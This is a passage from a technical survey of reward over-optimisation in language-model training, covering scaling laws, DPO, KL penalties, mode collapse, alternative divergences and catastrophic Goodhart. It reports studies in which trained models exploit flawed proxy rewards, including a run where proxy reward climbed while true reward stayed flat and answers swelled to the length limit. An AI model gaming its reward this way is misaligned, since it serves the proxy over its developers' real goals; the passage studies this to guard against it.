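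Stiennon and colleagues had noticed the same difference in policies trained with a penalty. When PPO and best-of-n had equal average proxy reward, labellers judged their summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policy was further from the base model. If both earn the same proxy reward and best-of-n has the smaller KL, best-of-n scores higher on the penalised objective for every positive β. PPO had therefore not found the best distribution for its own objective, though a network may be unable to represent that distribution. Beirami and colleagues' correction strengthens this argument, because the true KL of best-of-n is at most what the formula gives.

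### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. Instead of a gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones.

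For all three methods, this win rate first rose and then fell as the KL from the base model grew. With small values of β, which allow the model to move further from the base model, most runs peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model reached much higher KL values at the same settings and began to over-optimise almost immediately.

DPO, SLiC and IPO apply different losses to the same quantity, u, which is β times the gap between the preferred and the rejected text's log ratios to the base model. DPO's loss, −log σ(u), keeps falling as u grows, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart for a pair that people always judge the same way. SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − u), stops falling once u reaches 1. IPO's loss, (u − 1)², rises again beyond 1, so it penalises too wide a gap. IPO generally stayed closer to the base model than the other two, and the largest model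 trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. SLiC, however, performed much like DPO, so removing the incentive to keep widening the gap was not enough by itself to prevent over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d fit them about equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer the logarithmic form to a curve like the best-of-n law. The win rates also rose and then fell when Rafailov and colleagues replaced reverse KL with an estimate of forward KL from the base model, KL(a‖π).

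They trace the problem to the comparisons, which leave much of the policy undetermined. In the three-answer example with β at 1, suppose the data compare only A and B, and people prefer B 73% of the time. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever B is 1.05 times as likely as A. The intended target, with probabilities of 0.462, 0.484 and 0.054, meets this condition, but so does a policy with probabilities of 0.0049, 0.0051 and 0.99, which almost always gives C, an answer nobody has judged. That policy is 3.4 nats from the base model. KL-penalised reinforcement learning would penalise this distance because it computes the penalty on texts the policy generates, whereas DPO's loss contains no term for C.

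Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this by training a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences. Under all three methods, both sequences became less likely, while some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate well. Correcting for length, a well-known weakness of DPO, changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline. The experiments used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and a single model as judge, though trends were similar with another model, Gemma2-2b, and on a dialogue dataset.

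### How the KL budget depends on the data

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how their coefficients change with the number of comparisons. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed one. It treats gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and proves that the average gain over the base model is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

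K is the KL budget, the most the policy may diverge from the base model. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. If the gold rewards were known exactly, the KL-penalised target would raise the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of K = σ²/(2β²), so the gain would be σ√(2K). This explains the square-root growth that Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading did not explain. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt, and the best of N normally distributed rewards is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

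The paper recommends a KL budget that grows with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Because the growth is logarithmic, raising the budget requires many more comparisons. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats, and doubling that budget would take about 600 times as many.

The theorem alone doesn't imply that the gold reward will fall. The proof shows that the bound is nearly attainable with an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, the average gold reward equals the average proxy reward for every policy, so a larger budget can't lower it. The gold reward levels off once the information in the comparisons is used up. It falls only if the reward model has some further error, as real ones do.

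The accompanying experiment repeated Gao and colleagues' artificial set-up with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, based on Qwen3 models, were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the number of samples at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. With noiseless labels, that peak rose almost linearly with √(log M), which explained 97 to 99% of its variation. For the smallest proxy, however, log M explained 99.0% and √(log M) 99.2%, and ten data points can hardly distinguish such similar curves. With noisy labels the fit was looser, at about 95 to 96%.

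The researchers also computed the KL-penalised target directly, by weighting each of the 8,192 responses in proportion to exp(r(x)/β). Its peak gold reward followed the same pattern. They trained no policy, so training errors can't explain the limit. They also used no human labels, and they left tests with people and trained policies to future work.

When a model is trained against a flawed proxy, the true reward may not rise at all. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a failed run from October 2026 in which a language model was trained on legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Training against the proxy also lengthened the answers until they reached the length limit. More often, the true reward rises and then falls, according to *Lecture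 9* of the RLHF Book.

Over-optimisation appeared under every method these experiments tested, but larger reward models and more comparisons reduced it, and IPO nearly removed it at the largest size tested. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the measured laws as evidence that exploiting a proxy is a structural instability of this kind of training, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

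### Wrong reward, wrong target

To see whether distribution matching would avoid the problem, suppose that answer C in the running example is wrong but persuasive. The gold rewards of A, B and C are then 0, 1 and 0, while a flawed proxy gives them 0, 1 and 1.5. The KL-penalised target for this proxy is as follows.

| β | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | KL from base (nats) |
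|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 0.06 | 3.16 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises and then collapses. Each row describes a target rather than the result of a training run, so a method that matched these targets perfectly, by forward or reverse KL, would reproduce the whole pattern. For the last row, better matching could even give worse results, since a policy that fell short of that target might give the correct answer more often.

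The target only moves probability from texts with lower proxy scores to texts with higher ones. Texts with equal scores stay in the same proportions as in the base model, so the worse ones among them gain no advantage. The gold reward falls when the texts with the highest proxy scores are worse, on average, than those just below them.

GDC's target can limit this over-optimisation. If a pass-or-fail filter wrongly accepts C along with B, the target gives C a probability of 0.1, and once training reaches the target, the objective does not favour raising it further. KL-penalised training with the same filter as its reward gives C at most the same share, so the protection comes from the filter and the base model's proportions, not from forward KL. Plain reward maximisation has no such limit and could end up producing only C. The protection is also weak against mistakes that the base model makes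 often. If the filter wrongly accepted A along with B and rejected C, 72% of samples from the target would be wrong.

Distributional constraints offer another safeguard because they specify how often a feature should appear, but the developer still has to measure that feature correctly. Khalifa and colleagues' gender constraint, for example, set the share of biographies with certain pronouns, which served as a proxy for gender.

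A KL limit similarly reduces the damage without correcting the errors in the reward that cause it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge" and argues for correcting the reward. Whether another divergence, such as chi-squared, would limit the damage better depends partly on how heavy-tailed the reward's errors are.

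One way to correct the reward is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies if training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and the coefficients stay the same. The final gold reward is

d(α − γ log d + γ log k)

With k rounds, the improvement over a single round is γd log k, so the second round adds 0.69γd and the third adds 0.41γd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested a related procedure, which restarts the policy from the base model in every round and trains the reward model on all the comparisons so far. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, and the gold reward at a given KL improved, with smaller gains in later rounds.

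## Tuned models lose variety and other divergences are tried, 2022 to 2025

The over-optimisation experiments measured how good a policy's answers were, but not how much they differed from one another. In late 2022, users of OpenAI's tuned models began to notice that the answers were often nearly the same.

### A preference for 97

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared OpenAI's davinci, an untuned version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, and it frequently gave its chosen token a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42, while text-davinci-002 was strongly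 biased towards 97.

Raising the sampling temperature did little to restore variety to the replies about bugs. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so if tuning had only lowered the model's effective temperature, sampling above 1 should have undone the change. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed. At 1.9 they followed the same template but soon broke down into nonsense. Even after janus rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue, it repeated the original final sentence word for word.

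janus restored the variety with one prompt, which made the request look like a Python session generating a random number. Given this prompt, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution than davinci did. The tuned model could still spread its probability over many numbers, but it didn't do so when asked ordinary questions.

The post's original title named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the cause of mode collapse. Eleven days later, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning it on samples that labellers had rated highly, not by RLHF. Ordinary supervised training minimises forward KL from its training texts, which preserves variety only if those texts are varied. It usually has no KL penalty, so the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL can't explain the preference for 97.

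In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not appear. Across four prompts for random numbers, the untuned model, davinci, did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. Another of janus's examples, a story whose narrator always leaves early, also appeared in davinci's samples.

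A commenter objected that next-token entropy is a poor measure of variety. Paul Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI once accidentally over-optimised a model for positive sentiment, and its stories all ended in wedding parties. Such a model could have high entropy at each token and still end every story the same way. A workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, separates variety in token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

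### Variety at each stage of training

The blog posts compared finished products whose training OpenAI had only partly described. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their own models and measured variety after each stage. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons and ran PPO with a β of 0.05, using the supervised model as the base model. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. For a second task, following instructions, they used models that another group had trained in much the same way.

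GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with reference answers, both on inputs like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. In summarisation, best-of-16 did best on both the familiar Reddit posts and the unfamiliar news articles, followed by the PPO model and then the supervised model. Performance fell by about the same amount on news for all three. In instruction following, the PPO model did best. Its performance fell much less than the supervised model's on the hardest test, which put several steps into one request, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. On an easier set of unfamiliar instructions, the drops were about equal.

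To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and used three scores:

- a count of different word sequences, one to five words long, adjusted for the length of the output;
- the average difference in meaning between summaries, which a separate network estimates by turning each one into a vector;
- a score for logical variety, which rises when sentences contradict one another and falls when one implies another.

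They calculated each score in two ways. The per-input score compares the 16 summaries of a single post, and the across-input score compares one summary from each of many posts. Besides LLaMA, they trained OPT models, also from Meta, in five sizes. These are the results for the smallest and largest, where "supervised" is the model before PPO.

| OPT model and measure | Per input, supervised | Per input, PPO | Across inputs, supervised | Across inputs, PPO |
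|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, word sequences | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 125 million, meaning | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 6.7 billion, word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 6.7 billion, meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The largest PPO model wrote nearly the same summary of a given post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as before. LLaMA's responses to the same input also lost much of their variety in wording and meaning, though not in logic, and its responses to different inputs lost a little variety. Kirk and colleagues describe the loss across inputs as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pulls a model toward the same kind of text whatever the input. They write that the OPT models consistently lose variety in meaning across inputs, but their figures show no such loss at the largest size.

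These measurements cover only summaries. Early tests on instruction following found no meaningful differences, perhaps because the scores suit short outputs.

Kirk and colleagues then varied β from 0.01 to 1 and found that a larger β lowered per-input variety, and generally lowered quality too. They had expected a stronger penalty to preserve more variety, as the mathematics of the shared target implies. As β grows, the target approaches the supervised model, which is also where PPO starts, so a policy that stayed near its target would have kept most of its variety. The researchers didn't identify the cause, but it probably lies in the training run rather than the target.

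They conclude that current methods involve a trade-off between variety and performance on new inputs, and they leave open whether any method could avoid it. The best-of-16 results offer some hope that one could. Best-of-16 produced better summaries than PPO with the same reward model, and kept about as much across-input variety in wording and meaning as the supervised model. Its per-input variety is unknown, because the researchers measured that only for the supervised and PPO models.

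Newer models also lack variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that, on open-ended requests, individual models repeat themselves and models from different companies give strikingly similar answers. Because each company chooses its own KL penalty, the similarity between companies suggests shared causes, such as overlapping training data. But comparing finished models can't show which stage of training reduced their variety.

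### The same target with another divergence

If reverse KL causes the loss of variety, training toward the same target with another divergence should reduce it. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, tested this with a method called f-DPG. It works with any f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL:

D(π‖p) = Σ p(x) f(π(x)/p(x))

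Here f is a convex function (its graph never curves downward) with f(1) = 0. The function f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL from the target, and f(u) = −log u gives forward KL. When the target assigns zero probability to some texts, the formula needs an extra term, which is infinite for reverse KL and finite for the other divergences that Go and colleagues tested.

Only π(x) depends on the parameters, so differentiating each term gives f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇π(x). The same substitution as for REINFORCE then gives

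∇D(π‖p) = E[f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇log π(x)], with x drawn from π

This has the form of REINFORCE with −f′(π(x)/p(x)) as the reward. Go and colleagues call it a pseudo-reward because it changes as the policy changes. It depends only on t = p(x)/π(x), which is above 1 when the policy produces a text too rarely and below 1 when it does so too often. The next table shifts each pseudo-reward to be zero at t = 1, which doesn't affect the expected gradient. The exception is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. Its pseudo-reward jumps at t = 1, so the table leaves it unshifted.

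| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Text the target rules out | Text 1,000 times too common | Text 1,000 times too rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | t − 1 | −1 | −0.999 | 999 |
| Reverse KL | log t | −∞ | −6.9 | 6.9 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if t > 1, −0.5 if t < 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log[(1 + t)/2] | −0.69 | −0.69 | 6.2 |

Forward KL gives a very large reward to a rare text when the policy gives it far too little probability, so a single sample can dominate an update. Reverse KL penalises texts that are very unlikely under the target, which can confine the policy to a small set of texts that avoid the penalty. Total variation limits both the reward and the penalty, but neither shrinks as the policy gets close to the target. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, limits the penalty and lets the reward grow only slowly.

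However, Jensen–Shannon divergence is no better than reverse KL at bringing back an answer the policy has almost lost, because its reward also grows only logarithmically as that answer becomes rarer.

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2. In the sentiment task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text was positive, and β was 0.1. The target distribution therefore weighted each text's base probability by the tenth power of the classifier's probability, so a text judged 50% likely to be positive received about a thousandth of the weight of one judged certain to be positive.

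| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Reverse KL gave the most positive texts but little variety; Jensen–Shannon did best overall |
| A required word | All the other divergences beat forward KL; reverse KL was unusable when the target ruled out texts without the word |
| Biographies, half of them of women and all about science | Reverse KL came closest to the requirements, apparently with less variety |
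| Equal regard for Muslims and Christians | Total variation converged poorly because the base model was already near the target |
| Summaries naming at least four people, places or other entities | Jensen–Shannon came closer to the target than forward KL |

In the required-word task, training with forward KL did worse than the alternatives even when the researchers measured success by forward KL. They attribute this to noise in the gradient estimates, although larger batches reduced the noise without eliminating the difference in performance. A divergence that would be ideal with exact gradients can be a poor choice when the gradients are estimated from a few thousand samples.

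Across the tasks, reverse KL tended to meet the requirement best and keep the least variety, while forward KL tended to meet it least well and keep the most. Jensen–Shannon was consistently a good compromise. In the required-word task, however, reverse KL gave the policy lower entropy, but the generated sentences were not significantly less varied. The ranking held for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which was still small for 2023.

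A network may be unable to represent its target exactly, in which case each divergence leads to a different imperfect policy. To test whether this explained the low variety, Go and colleagues chose a target that the network could represent exactly. Entropy under reverse KL still fell sharply at first but later recovered, so at least part of the collapse was temporary, and stopping the run early would have made it look permanent. None of these divergences would restore variety if the target itself put most of its probability on a few texts, as later work found it often does.

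### Another penalty gives another target

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, changed the penalty for leaving the base model instead. Their method, f-DPO, starts from the objective

E[r(x)] − β D(π‖a)

where D can be any of several f-divergences. Because the penalty helps to define the best policy, changing it also changes the target. At the best policy, no small shift of probability between texts can raise the objective, so r(x) − β f′(π(x)/a(x)) must equal the same number, λ, for every text that keeps some probability. Solving for π(x) gives the target

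p(x) = a(x) g((r(x) − λ)/β)

where g is the inverse of f′ and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With reverse KL, g is an exponential and the target is the familiar one. With forward KL from the base model, KL(a‖π), it is

p(x) = β a(x) / (λ − r(x))

The exponential target of reverse KL lowers the probability of inferior texts much more sharply than the forward KL target does. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.01. Under reverse KL, the target gives C a probability of 5 in a million and A practically none. Under forward KL, it gives C 0.3% and A, the wrong answer, 0.7%. A forward KL penalty preserves the base model's outputs, including its mistakes. The same β isn't equally strict under both penalties, so the comparison shows only how the targets differ in shape.

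If B and C have equal rewards, every target in this family keeps them at the base model's ratio of nine to one. Changing the penalty this way can reduce the effect of a small difference in reward, but it can't make a rare answer more common relative to an equally good one.

As in DPO, Wang and colleagues solve the formula for the reward and train on pairs in which people preferred text w to text l. The loss is

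−log σ(β f′(π(w)/a(w)) − β f′(π(l)/a(l)))

With forward KL, the estimated reward of a text is −β a(x)/π(x). The reward of a preferred text can rise by at most β from its starting value, however likely the text becomes, but the reward of a rejected text can fall without limit as the text becomes rarer. Training can therefore lower the loss mostly by suppressing rejected texts.

The derivation works for both directions of KL, for Jensen–Shannon and for a range of divergences between the two KLs, but not for total variation or chi-squared. Total variation has no usable inverse g. Under chi-squared, the best policy can give a text zero probability, which adds a correction that differs from text to text and so doesn't cancel when people compare two texts.

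Wang and colleagues report that different divergences balanced reward and variety differently, and that f-DPO earned more reward than PPO at a given divergence from the base model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes other work that did use chi-squared, as a stricter penalty against over-optimisation. That goal differs from preserving variety, since a stricter penalty against unusual texts doesn't necessarily keep good ones varied.

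### Preferences become near-unanimous

The KL-penalised target can be narrow even when people's preferences are mixed. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer D to answer E, and the base model finds both equally likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, D's reward is 1 higher than E's. With β at 0.1, the target makes D about 22,000 times as likely as E, so the answer that 27% of people prefer almost disappears. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2024) calls this preference collapse. It occurs even when the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly.

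Setting β to 1 would give D 73% of the probability in this example, but only because the base model treats the two answers equally. If the base model made E nine times as likely as D, the target with β at 1 would give E 77%, although most people prefer D. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight one:

maximise E[r(x)] + H(π)

The target becomes p(x) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(x)), which reproduces the 73-to-27 split whatever the base model favours. But the sum covers all possible strings, most of which are gibberish. Unless the gibberish strings have extremely low rewards, they can take up most of the probability, so Xiao and colleagues use a modified version for natural language.

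Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep both terms. The first section's identity split the negative KL divergence into an entropy term and the average log probability of the policy's texts under the base model. Ordinary training gives the two terms the same weight, whereas Slocum and colleagues give them separate weights:

maximise E[r(x)] + α H(π) + β E[log a(x)]

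Repeating the earlier proof with these weights gives the target

p(x) = a(x)^(β/α) exp(r(x)/α) / Z

The weight α controls how strongly differences in reward affect the probabilities, and the ratio β/α controls how much of the base model's preference remains. Setting α equal to β gives the usual target. In the three-answer example, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the targets are as follows.

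| α | β | A (wrong) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.886 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.744 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.183 | 0.453 | 0.364 |

Doubling both weights barely changes the ratio of B to C. Doubling only α reduces the ratio from 9:1 to 3:1, which changing β in ordinary training could not do. Setting α to 1 spreads probability more evenly across the correct answers but also gives the wrong answer 18% of the probability.

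Slocum and colleagues call α = 1 proportional representation, because the target then follows the distribution of people's preferences, adjusted for the base model. They found that values between 1 and the ordinary training setting worked best. Part of the disagreement among raters is error, and a smaller α filters it out much as a majority vote would. In the dialogue data they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time. Whether a developer should preserve that disagreement depends on whether it reflects real differences in taste, as it may when raters compare poems, or error, as when they disagree about whether a date is correct.

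The split penalty also flattens the base model's preference for fluent text over nonsense, so with a large α, keeping the output coherent depends more on the reward. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, apply a similar flattening only to options that have already succeeded. They raise the base model's probabilities for those options to a power, usually one half, rescale them and train the policy toward the resulting ratios. If B and C were successful routes through a task, their ratio would again fall from nine to one to three to one, but the flattening would not raise the probability of failed routes. In navigation, puzzle and online shopping tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this gave the best combination of success and variety among the methods Ko and colleagues compared.

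### Do people prefer typical text?

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) places much of the blame on the preference data. It proposes that annotators favour familiar text even when a less familiar answer is equally good. If so, a reward model trained on their choices learns a bonus for text that is likely under the base model:

r(x) = true reward + γ log a(x)

where γ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the KL-penalised target gives

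p(x) = a(x)^(1 + γ/β) exp(true reward/β) / Z

The bias sharpens the base model's preferences, which is the opposite of what Slocum and colleagues' method does. If γ and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the ratio of B to C rises from 9:1 to 81:1 although both answers are correct. With separate weights, the exponent is (β + γ)/α, so lowering β to α − γ would cancel the bias. A developer who saw only the narrowed output couldn't tell whether biased annotators or unsuitable weights had caused it.

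Text-davinci-002 gives this account some support, because it became repetitive after supervised training on samples that labellers had rated highly. But a bias toward typical text would have made the untuned model's most likely number even more likely, whereas davinci's was 42 and text-davinci-002's was 97. OpenAI probably tuned text-davinci-002 from a model other than davinci, but janus found that this model had similar preferences to davinci.

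Two experiments also show that the data can't be the whole cause. The formula implies that a larger β weakens the effect of the bias, but Kirk and colleagues' summaries became less varied as β rose. In Go and colleagues' sentiment task, reverse KL produced much less variety than the other three divergences, although all four used the same classifier and target.

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The paper reports that this prompt produces more varied output, and janus reported the same effect from the imitation Python session. Tuned models therefore seem to retain some variety that ordinary prompts don't bring out, whether annotators' tastes or the training objective suppressed it.

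## Small divergence is shown to allow bad behaviour, 2024 to 2025

A policy can stay very close to the base model in KL and still do something the base model almost never does. KL is an average over the policy's texts, so a large change in a rare kind of text adds little to it. Suppose the base model produces a certain kind of text once in a billion attempts, and training raises its probability to 1% while leaving all other texts in their old proportions. The divergence is

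KL(π‖a) ≈ 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log(0.99) = 0.15 nats

A KL divergence of 0.15 nats is far below the 6 to 10 nats at which Ziegler and colleagues held their policies, so it would not raise concern. But if a flawed reward model scores these texts at 1,000 and all others near 0, the average proxy reward rises by 10. With β at 1, the penalty subtracts only 0.15.

An even worse policy would score higher on the penalised objective. With β at 1, the target distribution multiplies the rare text's probability by e¹⁰⁰⁰ and so produces almost nothing else. A hard limit of 10 nats on the KL divergence would rule out that policy but still allow one that produces the rare text 52% of the time.

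The calculation shows what a KL limit permits, but a weak optimiser may never find the text. A training run that sampled a million texts from the base model would have about one chance in a thousand of drawing it even once.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turned this calculation into a theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They wrote the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and asked how often the base model's texts receive extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

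Suppose a text from the base model scores above t with probability 1/t³. The policy raises this probability to 10/t, which adds at least 10 to the average score.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, base model | Probability above t, policy | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The policy can earn the same reward with less divergence by producing more extreme texts less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the proxy is heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any reward, however high, and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy earns that reward within that divergence. The policy gives texts with a proxy reward above t a total probability of c/t, where c is a constant set by the target reward. The divergence is then at most about (c/t) log(1/q), where q is the probability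 of those texts under the base model. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

The same change requires much more divergence when the reward has a light tail. If the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), the change at a threshold of 1,000 requires 9.9 nats instead of 0.15. For light-tailed rewards, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and any gain vanishes as the divergence approaches zero. So if the gold reward is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while their gold reward is no better than the base model's, an outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

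The paper also proves that the gold reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that the gold reward and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other and the gold reward has no upper limit. The theorem as printed omits independence, but according to the paper's discussion, the result needs it. In the target's formula, the factor exp(proxy/β) splits into exp(gold/β) times exp(error/β). When the error is independent of the gold reward, the second factor favours good and bad texts equally, so the gold reward rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward model.

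Independence is a strong condition. In one of the paper's examples, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for texts with gold rewards outside the range from −1 to 1, and for texts inside it the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher proxy scores never pushes the average gold reward far, because only mediocre texts have large errors. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, since the best of the mediocre texts need the smallest error to pass.)

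That example selects texts above a proxy threshold and uses no KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that this kind of selection also fails when errors are heavy-tailed, even if they are independent of the gold reward, provided the gold reward's tail is sufficiently lighter. An extremely high proxy score then usually comes from one extreme error, so the selected texts are no better than average.

### Tests of real reward models

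Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling (7 billion parameters) and a model based on Pythia (1.4 billion). They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Scores looked roughly normal for Starling on the Llama texts and for the Pythia model on random tokens, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

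Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token strings that Starling scored highly. The best string was so unlikely under the Llama model that a policy producing it in 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search didn't cover every string, and a light-tailed proxy suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. Still, the researchers found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these models.

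Independent light-tailed errors wouldn't cause the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, so the decline has no obvious explanation. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depend on quality, so that features that inflate the reward also make the text worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

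A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, since a checker with a maximum score of 1 can't give a rare text 1,000. But bounding can be harmful. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping a trading program's rewards would make a ruinous loss count the same as a large one.

### A penalty on the ratio itself

KL averages the logarithm of π(x)/a(x), which is why a ten-million-fold increase costs so little. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

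χ²(π‖a) = E[π(x)/a(x)] − 1, with x drawn from π

In the opening example, chi-squared is about 100,000. Under a chi-squared limit of 0.15, the policy could raise the rare text's probability only to about 12 in a million, and the average proxy reward would rise by 0.012 instead of 10.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a reason to prefer this measure that goes beyond its strictness. Developers train a reward model on samples from the base model, so its errors are smallest, on average, on texts like those. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, limits how much larger they can be on the policy's texts:

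average error under π ≤ √[(1 + χ²(π‖a)) × mean squared error under a]

Chi-squared therefore measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to the policy. The inequality requires only that the mean squared error be finite. This is true of many heavy-tailed errors, including any that follow the power law in the table above.

Chi-squared alone doesn't fit DPO's derivation, so Huang and colleagues add a KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero, and use half of chi-squared as defined here. Their method, χPO, then follows DPO's derivation with a different function of the ratio:

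−log σ(β φ(π(w)/a(w)) − β φ(π(l)/a(l))), where φ(z) = z + log z

DPO uses φ(z) = log z, while χPO adds z to this and also clips the difference between the two scores. The added z hardly matters when a text is rarer than under the base model, but it dominates when a text is much more common. Suppose nearly all texts have a reward of 0, one very rare text has a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. DPO's target makes the rare text about 22,000 times as likely as under the base model, and χPO's makes it 8.8 times as likely.

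χPO reduces over-optimisation in the version of the running example where C is wrong but persuasive. With β at 0.1, the KL-penalised target gives the correct answer, B, a probability of 6%, while χPO's target gives it 79%. The new penalty is stricter at the same β, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the KL-penalised target gives at most 63% correct answers at any β. χPO can still over-optimise when β is too small. With β at 0.01, its target almost always gives C.

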